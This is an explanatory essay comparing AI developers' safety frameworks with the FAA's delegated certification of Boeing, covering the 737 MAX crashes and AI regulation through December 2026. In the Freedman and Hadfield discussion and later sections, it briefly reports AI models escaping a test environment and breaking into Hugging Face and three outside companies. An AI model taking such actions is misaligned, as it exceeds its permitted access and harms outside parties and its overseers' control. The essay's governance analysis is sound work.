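# Voluntary AI safety frameworks compared with delegated aircraft certification

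## The two arrangements and the warning drawn from Boeing

Aircraft makers and AI developers both judge the safety of some of their own products. In the United States, a company such as Boeing does part of that work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, assess their safety largely under policies the companies wrote themselves. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, several writers on AI treated the aviation arrangement as a warning about the AI one.

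### Certification, delegation and safety frameworks

Certification is a public body's formal finding that a product meets the safety standards set by law. If the law forbids selling or using the product without that finding, the body is a certifying regulator, as the FAA is. On 8 March 2017, the FAA approved the design of the 737-8, the first model in the 737 MAX family, by amending the certificate it had first issued for the 737 in 1967.

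Under delegated certification, the regulator authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on the regulator's behalf. The FAA does this under a federal statute, through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. A company that holds an ODA runs a unit of "authorized representatives", who check designs against FAA rules while remaining on the company's payroll. According to the FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*, the holder of an ODA for aircraft design may make findings but may not issue the type certificate, the document that approves the design.

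The FAA intended company staff to handle familiar, low-risk items and its own engineers to keep the novel and safety-critical ones. On the 737 MAX, the share of certification tasks that the FAA delegated to Boeing rose from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the agency approved the aircraft. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

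This differs from self-certification, though some writers on AI call it that. Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its product meets binding public standards, sells it without prior approval and answers to a regulator afterwards. The European Union's CE mark works this way for many goods. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the manufacturer must test against agreed standards, keep technical documentation and accept legal responsibility, while authorities spot-check goods on the market and can order recalls.

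A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Developers began publishing frameworks in 2023 as voluntary commitments, which no law required and no public body could enforce as such. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had set that threshold itself and also decided what the test results meant.

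### The 737 MAX case

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS to the 737 MAX because the new model's larger engines, and their position on the aircraft, made it less stable in some conditions. The software relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, although the aircraft carried two. In each crash that sensor gave false readings. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because the FAA had agreed to let Boeing leave it out of the flight crew manual.

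Boeing's employees had made most of the safety findings and did not pass on everything they knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Four authorized representatives knew of this evidence, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share it. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

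A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the auditors judged that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make its staff independent enough. Much of the trouble therefore lay in what the rules allowed, and enforcing them more strictly might not have fixed it.

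### How writers on AI took up the case

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made the comparison before AI safety frameworks existed, in a section of *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) titled "Self-Regulation and the Boeing 737 MAX Crashes". They traced the suspected root of the crashes to the FAA's weak oversight of MCAS, which they attributed to delegation. Before the ODA programme, they wrote, the FAA appointed individual engineers inside a company who reported directly to the agency. Under the programme, the company chose and managed the staff who did the checking, and the FAA oversaw their unit mainly through spot checks. They also cited a 2015 audit, which found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing work for the FAA, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

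Clark and Hadfield concluded that governments face intense pressure to hand regulatory duties to the firms they regulate, even where lives depend on the outcome. They also concluded that any such scheme needs adequate government oversight, with steady funding that matches its true cost. They favoured moving the duties to independent private regulators under public supervision, but saw Boeing as a warning about that proposal too, since a government that neglects to supervise its delegates might also neglect to supervise licensed regulators. Their section on the MAX is next to one on the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which failed even though they were separate firms.

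By July 2024 the lesson drawn from Boeing had become simpler. The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), a short piece by a Washington advocacy group, used the crashes to argue that AI needs binding, enforced rules. Its account of motive is fair. AI executives probably mean what they say about risk, but a close launch date makes shortcuts tempting, and a shortcut taken once can become a habit. The piece also noted in passing that "unlike aviation, AI safety is not legislated", but did not address how that difference affects the comparison.

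Brundage and colleagues return to Boeing in an appendix on aviation, as part of a long case for outside audits of AI companies. They infer that a company that certifies itself has a dangerous conflict of interest, especially under commercial pressure, so auditors of frontier AI must be "genuinely independent third parties". They add that overseers who lack technical expertise may become "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee. They write that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, but the House committee's figure of 79 out of 91 tasks is about 87%. Their argument still holds with the lower figure. They also say aviation has an exceptional safety record, partly because people will not fly with airlines they think unsafe.

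By contrast, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), a commentary published in *Fortune* that August, uses Boeing as an example of a company subject to outside oversight. The same Hadfield wrote it with Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom. They were responding to two disclosures. OpenAI had reported that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had then reported that its own models had broken into three outside companies some months before. Freedman and Hadfield find it odd that AI companies alone decide what counts as safe, because if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it would not be the only one to decide whether the aircraft could fly. They call for licensed outside verifiers and do not mention the 737 MAX.

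The example is legally correct, because only the FAA could issue the certificate, but it is doubtful as an account of what happened with MCAS. Boeing had the simulator result and the FAA apparently did not, so Boeing decided that point alone. Both uses of Boeing can be right. American aviation has an outside regulator with the power to refuse, which AI companies mostly do not face, but on the 737 MAX the FAA relied so heavily on Boeing that this power did little good.

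*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) focuses on this reliance. "Normalization of deviance" is a sociologist's term for an organisation getting used to departing from its own standards when nothing bad follows immediately. The 737 MAX is one of the paper's cases. In its account, trust between Boeing and the FAA had replaced independent verification after decades of mostly successful work together. This differs from a plain conflict of interest, which exists from the first day, because misplaced trust grows out of a good record.

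### The warning as an argument

With their differences set aside, the writers who use the crashes as a warning share an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. The FAA let Boeing's own employees make most of the safety findings on the 737 MAX.
2. Those employees worked under commercial pressure and without enough independent checking, and this helped a dangerous design to reach passengers.
3. Frontier AI developers also judge the safety of their own products, under commercial pressure and without enough independent checking.
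4. The two arrangements are alike in the respects that caused the failure in aviation.
5. Therefore AI developers' judgements of their own models are liable to let dangerous models through.

The task counts adequately support the first premise, but the causal claim in the second is harder to prove. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure denied that the crashes had a single cause, and listed faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy by Boeing's management and poor oversight by the FAA. It also pointed out that the FAA had delegated work for more than fifty years and that aviation authorities in other countries do so too, so delegation alone can hardly be sufficient for disaster. The premise needs the weaker claim that the way the FAA and Boeing ran delegation made the failure more likely. The withheld simulator result and the inspector general's findings are good evidence for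 that claim.

The argument's claim about AI companies also has support, although outsiders do assess some frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that most of these assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, and that a developer that gives assessors access to non-public material can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

The fourth premise, that the cause of the harm at Boeing has a counterpart in AI, usually goes unstated. The Center for AI Policy, for example, argues from Boeing's incentives to those of AI companies and treats the likeness as obvious. The conclusion does not follow without this premise, because two arrangements can share a feature that did no harm in either. Whether the premise is true also depends on which cause is meant. Commercial pressure on the people doing the checking is easy to recognise in both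 industries. But if the cause was a regulator that trusted too much, or managers at the regulator who overruled their own engineers, it can have a counterpart in AI only if someone there fills the regulator's role.

Four differences between the two arrangements could weaken the premise. First, the FAA had legal power to approve or refuse aircraft before it delegated any of that power to Boeing, whereas the safety framework began as a company's promise. Second, Boeing's staff checked designs against public airworthiness rules, whereas AI developers have largely chosen their own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Third, aviation has accident investigation boards, which have legal powers to find out why an aircraft crashed and are separate from the regulator and from the courts that assign blame. Indonesian and Ethiopian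 investigators examined the two MAX crashes, but Freedman and Hadfield complain that the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to report them. Fourth, aviation keeps public crash records, from which anyone can work out how many people die for a given amount of flying, while AI has no obvious equivalent of a crash or a flight to count.

Two complications apply to all four. First, an AI developer may release several models in a year, so evidence about one may arrive after its successor is already in use. The 737 MAX, by contrast, spent years in certification and then seventeen months in passenger service before the first crash. Second, some harms may never be discovered. People notice an airliner crash within minutes, but Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three companies only months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it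 to go back through its records.

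## What statutory authority gave aviation delegation

The FAA could delegate authority to Boeing because Congress had first given that authority to the FAA. Section 44702 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of certificates*, allows the FAA Administrator to issue several kinds of certificate, including the type certificate for a design and the airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Subsection (d) allows the Administrator to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate to "a qualified private person" or an employee whom that person supervises. The delegate may also issue the certificate.

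Congress authorised delegation in 1958, when it created the FAA. In 2005 the agency combined its delegation schemes for companies into the ODA programme. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) gives section 44702(d) as the legal basis. The motive was largely practical, since the FAA says it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry. In May 2019 its Aircraft Certification Service had 1,370 staff, while about 7,300 private delegates supported certification work across the country, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a staff briefing for a hearing.

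### From application to type certificate

*FAA Aviation Certification* (Elwell, 2019), testimony to Congress by the FAA's deputy administrator, divides design approval into four stages. The FAA first sets the certification basis, the rules that the particular design must meet. If existing rules do not cover a novel feature, the agency writes special conditions for it, a task it cannot delegate.

Next, the company and the FAA agree on a plan for showing that the design meets each rule. The FAA decides at this point where to involve its own engineers and which findings to leave to the company's ODA unit. It may change this division later, as it did on the 737 MAX.

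Most of the delegated work happens in the next stage, analysis and testing. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and someone acting for the government must find that it does. When the FAA delegates an item, Boeing employees do both jobs. The arrangement then depends heavily on how far the ODA unit can act independently of the rest of the company.

In the last stage, the FAA reviews the work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the type certificate if it is satisfied.

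The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), Subpart D of Part 183 of the federal aviation regulations, sets the rules for the unit. A company must have suitable experience, facilities and staff, and the unit may perform only the functions listed in a manual that the FAA has approved. The company must give unit members enough authority to do the work and protect them from conflicting duties and "other interference". It must also keep the records behind its design approvals for as long as the authorisation lasts. No member may issue a certificate or other approval until the FAA has made every finding it reserved for itself.

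### The powers the FAA kept

Delegation left the FAA with wide powers over both Boeing and its aircraft:

- It can decline to delegate a task, reserve any finding for its own staff and refuse the final certificate.
- It can inspect the company's facilities, products and records "at any time and for any reason".
- It can reconsider anything a delegate has done, and must change or reverse an action that it decides was unreasonable or unwarranted. Anyone affected by the action can ask it to do so.
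- It can take back a delegation at any time, for any reason the Administrator considers appropriate, and can suspend or end a company's whole ODA.
- It can ground aircraft and issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect or repair an aircraft or to change how crews operate it.

The FAA's powers to ground aircraft and issue airworthiness directives come from its general authority over aviation safety, so it would have them even if it had never delegated anything. Apart from the power to refuse the certificate, its other powers mostly concern the people who do the checking.

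The FAA used its powers over the aircraft after each 737 MAX crash. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals so that crews would know how to respond if the software pushed the nose down, but it let the aircraft keep flying. According to the preliminary accident report, the Ethiopian Airlines pilots cut off the electric trim as the directive described but could not recover the aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after that crash and after foreign authorities had begun to do so.

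### How Boeing lost and regained its certificate powers

The FAA also took back some of the authority it had delegated. In a letter of 26 November 2019, quoted by the aviation news outlet AIN (2019), it told Boeing that it would itself issue the airworthiness certificates for all newly built 737 MAX aircraft. It would do so until it was confident in Boeing's quality control and delivery processes, among other things. The agency told AIN that it had enough inspectors to match Boeing's expected deliveries. When the FAA cleared the MAX to return to service in November 2020, it kept the power to issue these certificates for every new MAX built since the grounding.

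The 787 followed in 2022, after Boeing had stopped deliveries over production flaws such as unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels. In February, New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported that the FAA would issue the certificates for all 787s once deliveries resumed, and called this a significant departure from usual practice.

Published accounts disagree about when Boeing lost the authority to certify its own 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. AeroCorner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) dates the loss to January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's own statements give 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. The FAA's response to the panel failure included a different measure, which limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. The 787 date is also slightly unclear because, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA had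 already been issuing certificates for some 787s to keep its inspectors in practice.

Boeing regained the power to issue certificates in two steps. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue them for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) then restored the power for all aircraft of both types from 20 July 2026, after Boeing's and the agency's checks had produced comparable findings on production quality for eight months. Between the two steps, Boeing kept the rest of its ODA, which the agency had renewed for three years in May 2025.

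Alternating weeks let the FAA usefully compare Boeing's work with its own, though Boeing's staff presumably knew that the agency was watching. The comparison also concerned how aircraft were built, whereas the flaw in MCAS was in its design. A final inspection could confirm that a new MAX matched the approved design without revealing that flaw, because the FAA had approved MCAS as part of that design.

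News reports often wrongly call this arrangement self-certification. In the Associated Press report *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Funk (2026) writes that the FAA ended the company's "right to self-certify" the 787. Shepardson (2026), in the Reuters report *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, more accurately describes it as authority that the agency had revoked and then restored. Elwell had told Congress that "delegation is not self-certification". The FAA has an interest in that distinction, but the history of these certificates supports it. Boeing issued no airworthiness certificates for new MAX jets for almost six years because the FAA had revoked a power that had never belonged to the company.

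### How the authority failed on the 737 MAX

The FAA had ample legal power while it was certifying the 737 MAX. According to a submission to the Senate Commerce Committee, the agency could have kept any item for its own staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA set up after the crashes with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the agency first kept the safety documents for MCAS and then passed them to Boeing. The JATR also found that the FAA had initially let Boeing's ODA unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and more later. Boeing's representatives were therefore approving some of the methods of proof as well as the results.

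According to the JATR, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, while Boeing had about 1,500 authorized representatives. Of the 45, 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. The panel concluded that the FAA could not independently assess how Boeing had used its delegated powers on MCAS.

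Boeing's representatives also kept the agency short of information. The withheld simulator result is the best-known example, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes others:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees had feared that presenting it as a new function could bring more certification and training work.
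- In 2016 a representative questioned how MCAS would behave if it activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble with exactly that. Boeing decided that the behaviour did not really violate a requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concern to the FAA.
- In 2017 a representative did not tell the FAA that an alert, meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed, was not working on most of the fleet. The alert was not classed as critical to safety, but the approved design required it.

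Subpart D requires a company to tell the FAA about any condition that could lead the agency to find a product unsafe. But this duty applies after the ODA unit has issued an approval or certificate for the product, so it did little to bring out doubts about a design still under review. Boeing's internal procedures also made informal contact harder by placing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers. The JATR judged that this prevented free communication.

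Evidence of pressure on Boeing's staff is fairly strong in general and weaker for MCAS in particular. The committee says in one place that 39% of representatives in Boeing's 2016 survey had "experienced" undue pressure, and in another that they "perceived potential" undue pressure, which is a milder claim. HeraldNet's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019) drew on interviews with people who knew the system, but none of them had worked on certifying MCAS. The JATR reported signs of undue pressure on people doing delegated work. A former Boeing safety engineer told *The Seattle Times* that before the ODA programme, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not judge a design as the FAA would. The engineer believed that this check no longer existed.

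The FAA was under pressure too. Its senior managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including over the rudder cables on the 737 MAX. In a survey of the agency's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff surveyed had replied. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its employees had warned against moving engineers from early checks to later audits. They predicted that audits would probably miss unsafe features and that many aircraft could enter service with those features. Elwell testified that Congress had instead directed the agency to delegate more, in a law passed in October 2018, the same month as the Lion Air crash.

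Boeing had little reason to fear penalties. In late 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations against the company for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the terms. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred. The settlement also included the condition that the two top officials in Boeing's ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company, which suggests that the FAA already doubted the unit's independence while the MAX was under review.

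Republicans on the committee called the Democratic staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the JATR and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) separately reached the same main findings about oversight. The OIG made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

### How much of the work Boeing did

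Brundage and colleagues put Boeing's share of the certification work on its 737 MAX at 96%, a commonly cited figure. Official sources give several similar percentages, but these measure different things.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2013 that the FAA's delegates performed more than 90% of its certification activities. In May 2019 it told committee staff that the figure referred to the range of activities open to delegates, not the amount of work they did. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* shows how easily readers could take it as the amount of work. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) did count activities, and found that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Elwell also gave 94%, but only for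 the analysis and testing stage, and said the FAA did not delegate the other stages.

The 96% figure seems to come from *The New York Times*, which reported in July 2019, citing an FAA official, that Boeing was certifying that share of its own work by 2018. The FAA had already approved the 737 MAX in 2017. The best figure for the MAX is still about 87%, from the count of delegated tasks in November 2016.

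Even an accurate percentage of tasks delegated is a poor measure of risk, because it weights every task equally. If the FAA had delegated only the safety documents for MCAS, the percentage would have been tiny and the aircraft might still have crashed.

### The case for delegation

The JATR severely criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing, but held that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged. It recommended that the agency be more directly involved in the areas most critical to safety.

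The Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) was more favourable, and defended the certification system as a whole, including delegation. The committee was an independent panel that the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the crashes. Every expert who answered its question thought the FAA would have examined the MAX no more rigorously as a new type of aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called the resulting conclusion "utterly incorrect", because many newer rules did not apply to an aircraft treated as a version of the old 737. That dispute is about which rules applied, and would have arisen even if FAA staff had made every finding themselves.

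Defenders of delegation can also point to a good safety record. Elwell told Congress that U.S. airlines had suffered one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over ten years, and that FAA engineers and test pilots had spent 110,000 hours on the MAX. The safety record is some evidence for delegation, given how long the FAA has delegated work, but it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened abroad on foreign airlines. The hours are harder to interpret, because an agency can spend a great deal of time on an aircraft and still misunderstand a critical system.

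Congress kept delegation but narrowed it. Since December 2020, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings on a critical feature of an airliner until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. A feature is critical if its failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, so the limit depends on how engineers classify the hazard. Routine tasks are exempt. In September 2022, the FAA also required companies to investigate and report every allegation of interference with their ODA staff, and gave those staff a clear way to reach FAA officials.

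The FAA examined the next version of the aircraft more closely. When the FAA (2026) approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 that August, after almost a decade of review, it stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software. The FAA could take back this work without a new relationship with Boeing because the work was already its own to delegate.

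### Four ways to judge a product's safety

Several arrangements for overseeing Boeing and AI differ in who writes the standard, who applies it and what a public body can do about the result. Much of the confusion over Boeing and AI comes from treating these arrangements as one.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who judges the product | Approval before sale or use | Powers of the public body |
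|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct certification | Regulator | Regulator's staff | Required | Refuse or withdraw approval; ground or order repairs |
| Delegated certification | Regulator | Partly the manufacturer's staff, acting for the regulator | Required | The same, plus the power to reverse a delegate's finding or end the delegation |
| Self-certification | Regulator | Manufacturer | Not required | Test products on the market; order recalls; seek penalties |
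| Voluntary commitment | Company | Company, or assessors it invites | Not required | None that comes from the commitment |

American car safety law is an example of self-certification. Under a statute dating from 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for vehicles but does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle meets the standards and attaches a permanent label saying so. It is illegal to sell a vehicle that does not comply, or to issue a certificate that the manufacturer, using reasonable care, has reason to know is false.

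NHTSA checks vehicles after they go on sale. It buys them from dealers and tests them, investigates complaints and can demand records. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the agency within five working days, notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. If the manufacturer disputes the defect, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing its case, and a court can impose civil penalties. A car can be legally defective even if it meets every specific standard, so the agency can act on some dangers it did not foresee when it wrote its rules.

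When certification is delegated, the public loses some independent checking because the regulator no longer makes every finding itself, but the product still needs approval. Self-certification, which carmakers use, removes that requirement too. The carmaker's engineers act only for their employer, and the government has no delegation to cancel if it stops trusting them. The government still has power over the product and a binding standard, so a carmaker cannot relax a crash-test requirement when a new model would fail it.

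Under a voluntary commitment, the company writes the standard, applies it and may amend it. If it breaks the commitment, it may lose customers or staff, and general law on deception or negligence may sometimes apply. AI safety frameworks began as commitments of this kind. When Anthropic's staff judged Claude Opus 4 against the company's weapons threshold, they acted only for the company, whereas a Boeing representative who signs a finding of compliance acts for the FAA, which can reverse the finding.

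A government cannot discipline an AI developer by withdrawing its right to judge its own models in the way the FAA withdrew Boeing's, because no public body delegated that right to the developer. The government may find other ways to stop a release, and some laws now bind developers directly. Taking back delegated work also requires people who can do it. The FAA could take over issuing the MAX certificates in 2019 because it had inspectors ready to issue them. A government that wanted to take over the assessment of frontier models would need a legal basis and enough qualified staff.

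## What binds AI developers in December 2026

No regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a frontier model before its release, so AI still has no counterpart to the FAA. But the largest developers' safety frameworks are no longer voluntary. Since January 2026 California has required those companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect their duties under EU law. In June the US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although it had no certification system and had published no standard that the models had to meet.

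### Company frameworks and the power to revise them

A safety framework on its own is a voluntary commitment that its developer can rewrite, and competition has led developers to loosen theirs. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3, in February 2026, made that commitment conditional. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

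That reasoning may be right, and no company could have set every threshold well in 2023. But Boeing also had a strong competitor, the Airbus A320neo, when it designed the 737 MAX, and it could not relax an airworthiness rule for that reason. It would have had to ask the FAA for an exemption.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, using the president's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place later White House statements list SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

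1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

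On paper, the accord resembles Boeing's ODA more closely than the early frameworks did, because some employees have the separate job of checking their colleagues' work. The accord also calls for an outside auditor. But Boeing's representatives acted for the FAA, which could overrule them, while the accord's internal teams and auditors report to the company's own board.

Nobody can enforce the accord, which creates no regulatory requirements, sets no penalties, and gives no public body the power to hold back a model. The text allows that laws or regulations may follow. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting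 responsibility" for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

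The promise about the board is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January. The standards due by then are "minimum internal standards", so the companies will write the standards that their auditors apply. An auditor hired in December may start work before those standards exist.

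Seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including commitments on outside testing before release and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to grade all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

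These scores cover the first two years of such promises and may not describe the same companies now. They also measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero. Some firms have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, but the public still could not tell which companies had kept that promise. The accord has the same weakness unless the auditors publish their findings, and the dates agreed in December do not require that.

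### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks.

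California's SB 53 requires the AI developers it covers to have a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own. Having a framework is no longer voluntary for these companies, but each still decides most of what its framework demands. The law lists the subjects to cover, such as how the developer defines its capability thresholds, but does not say where the thresholds should be. A developer can rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

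California's law gives nobody the power to stop a release, and its penalties are small. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the framework duties. Boeing's $12 million settlement with the FAA in 2015 was also tiny compared with its profits, but the FAA could also have refused Boeing a certificate, while California can rely only on fines and publicity.

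New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would have made the first judgement about that risk. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

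Like the other state measures, Illinois's SB 315 regulates what developers publish and report but lets them decide whether to release a model. The future of these measures is somewhat uncertain because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, began to apply in August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

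A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the Commission. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, but Meta must still meet the duties the code covers and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

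Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model's risks, but does not have to wait for approval. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

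This is close to carmakers' self-certification, although the duties are looser than a crash-test rule. A carmaker must meet a figure the government chose, while under the code an AI developer defines and justifies its own levels of acceptable risk. The AI Office can object to the justification, so it has more influence over a framework's content than California does.

### The June order on access before release

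The federal government's position is harder to classify. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws. It told agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

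Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

An article in Just Security, a legal and policy site, explains that the order had to be voluntary because a compulsory permit would have needed a statute, and the order does not invoke one. The writers expected courts to block a mandatory permit that lacked plausible statutory backing. In aviation, Congress granted that authority before the FAA certified anything.

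The administration finished the framework by early August and has refused to publish it. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government told the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project on 30 October that every record it had found was exempt from disclosure. The 60 pages of records included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The nonprofit had also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

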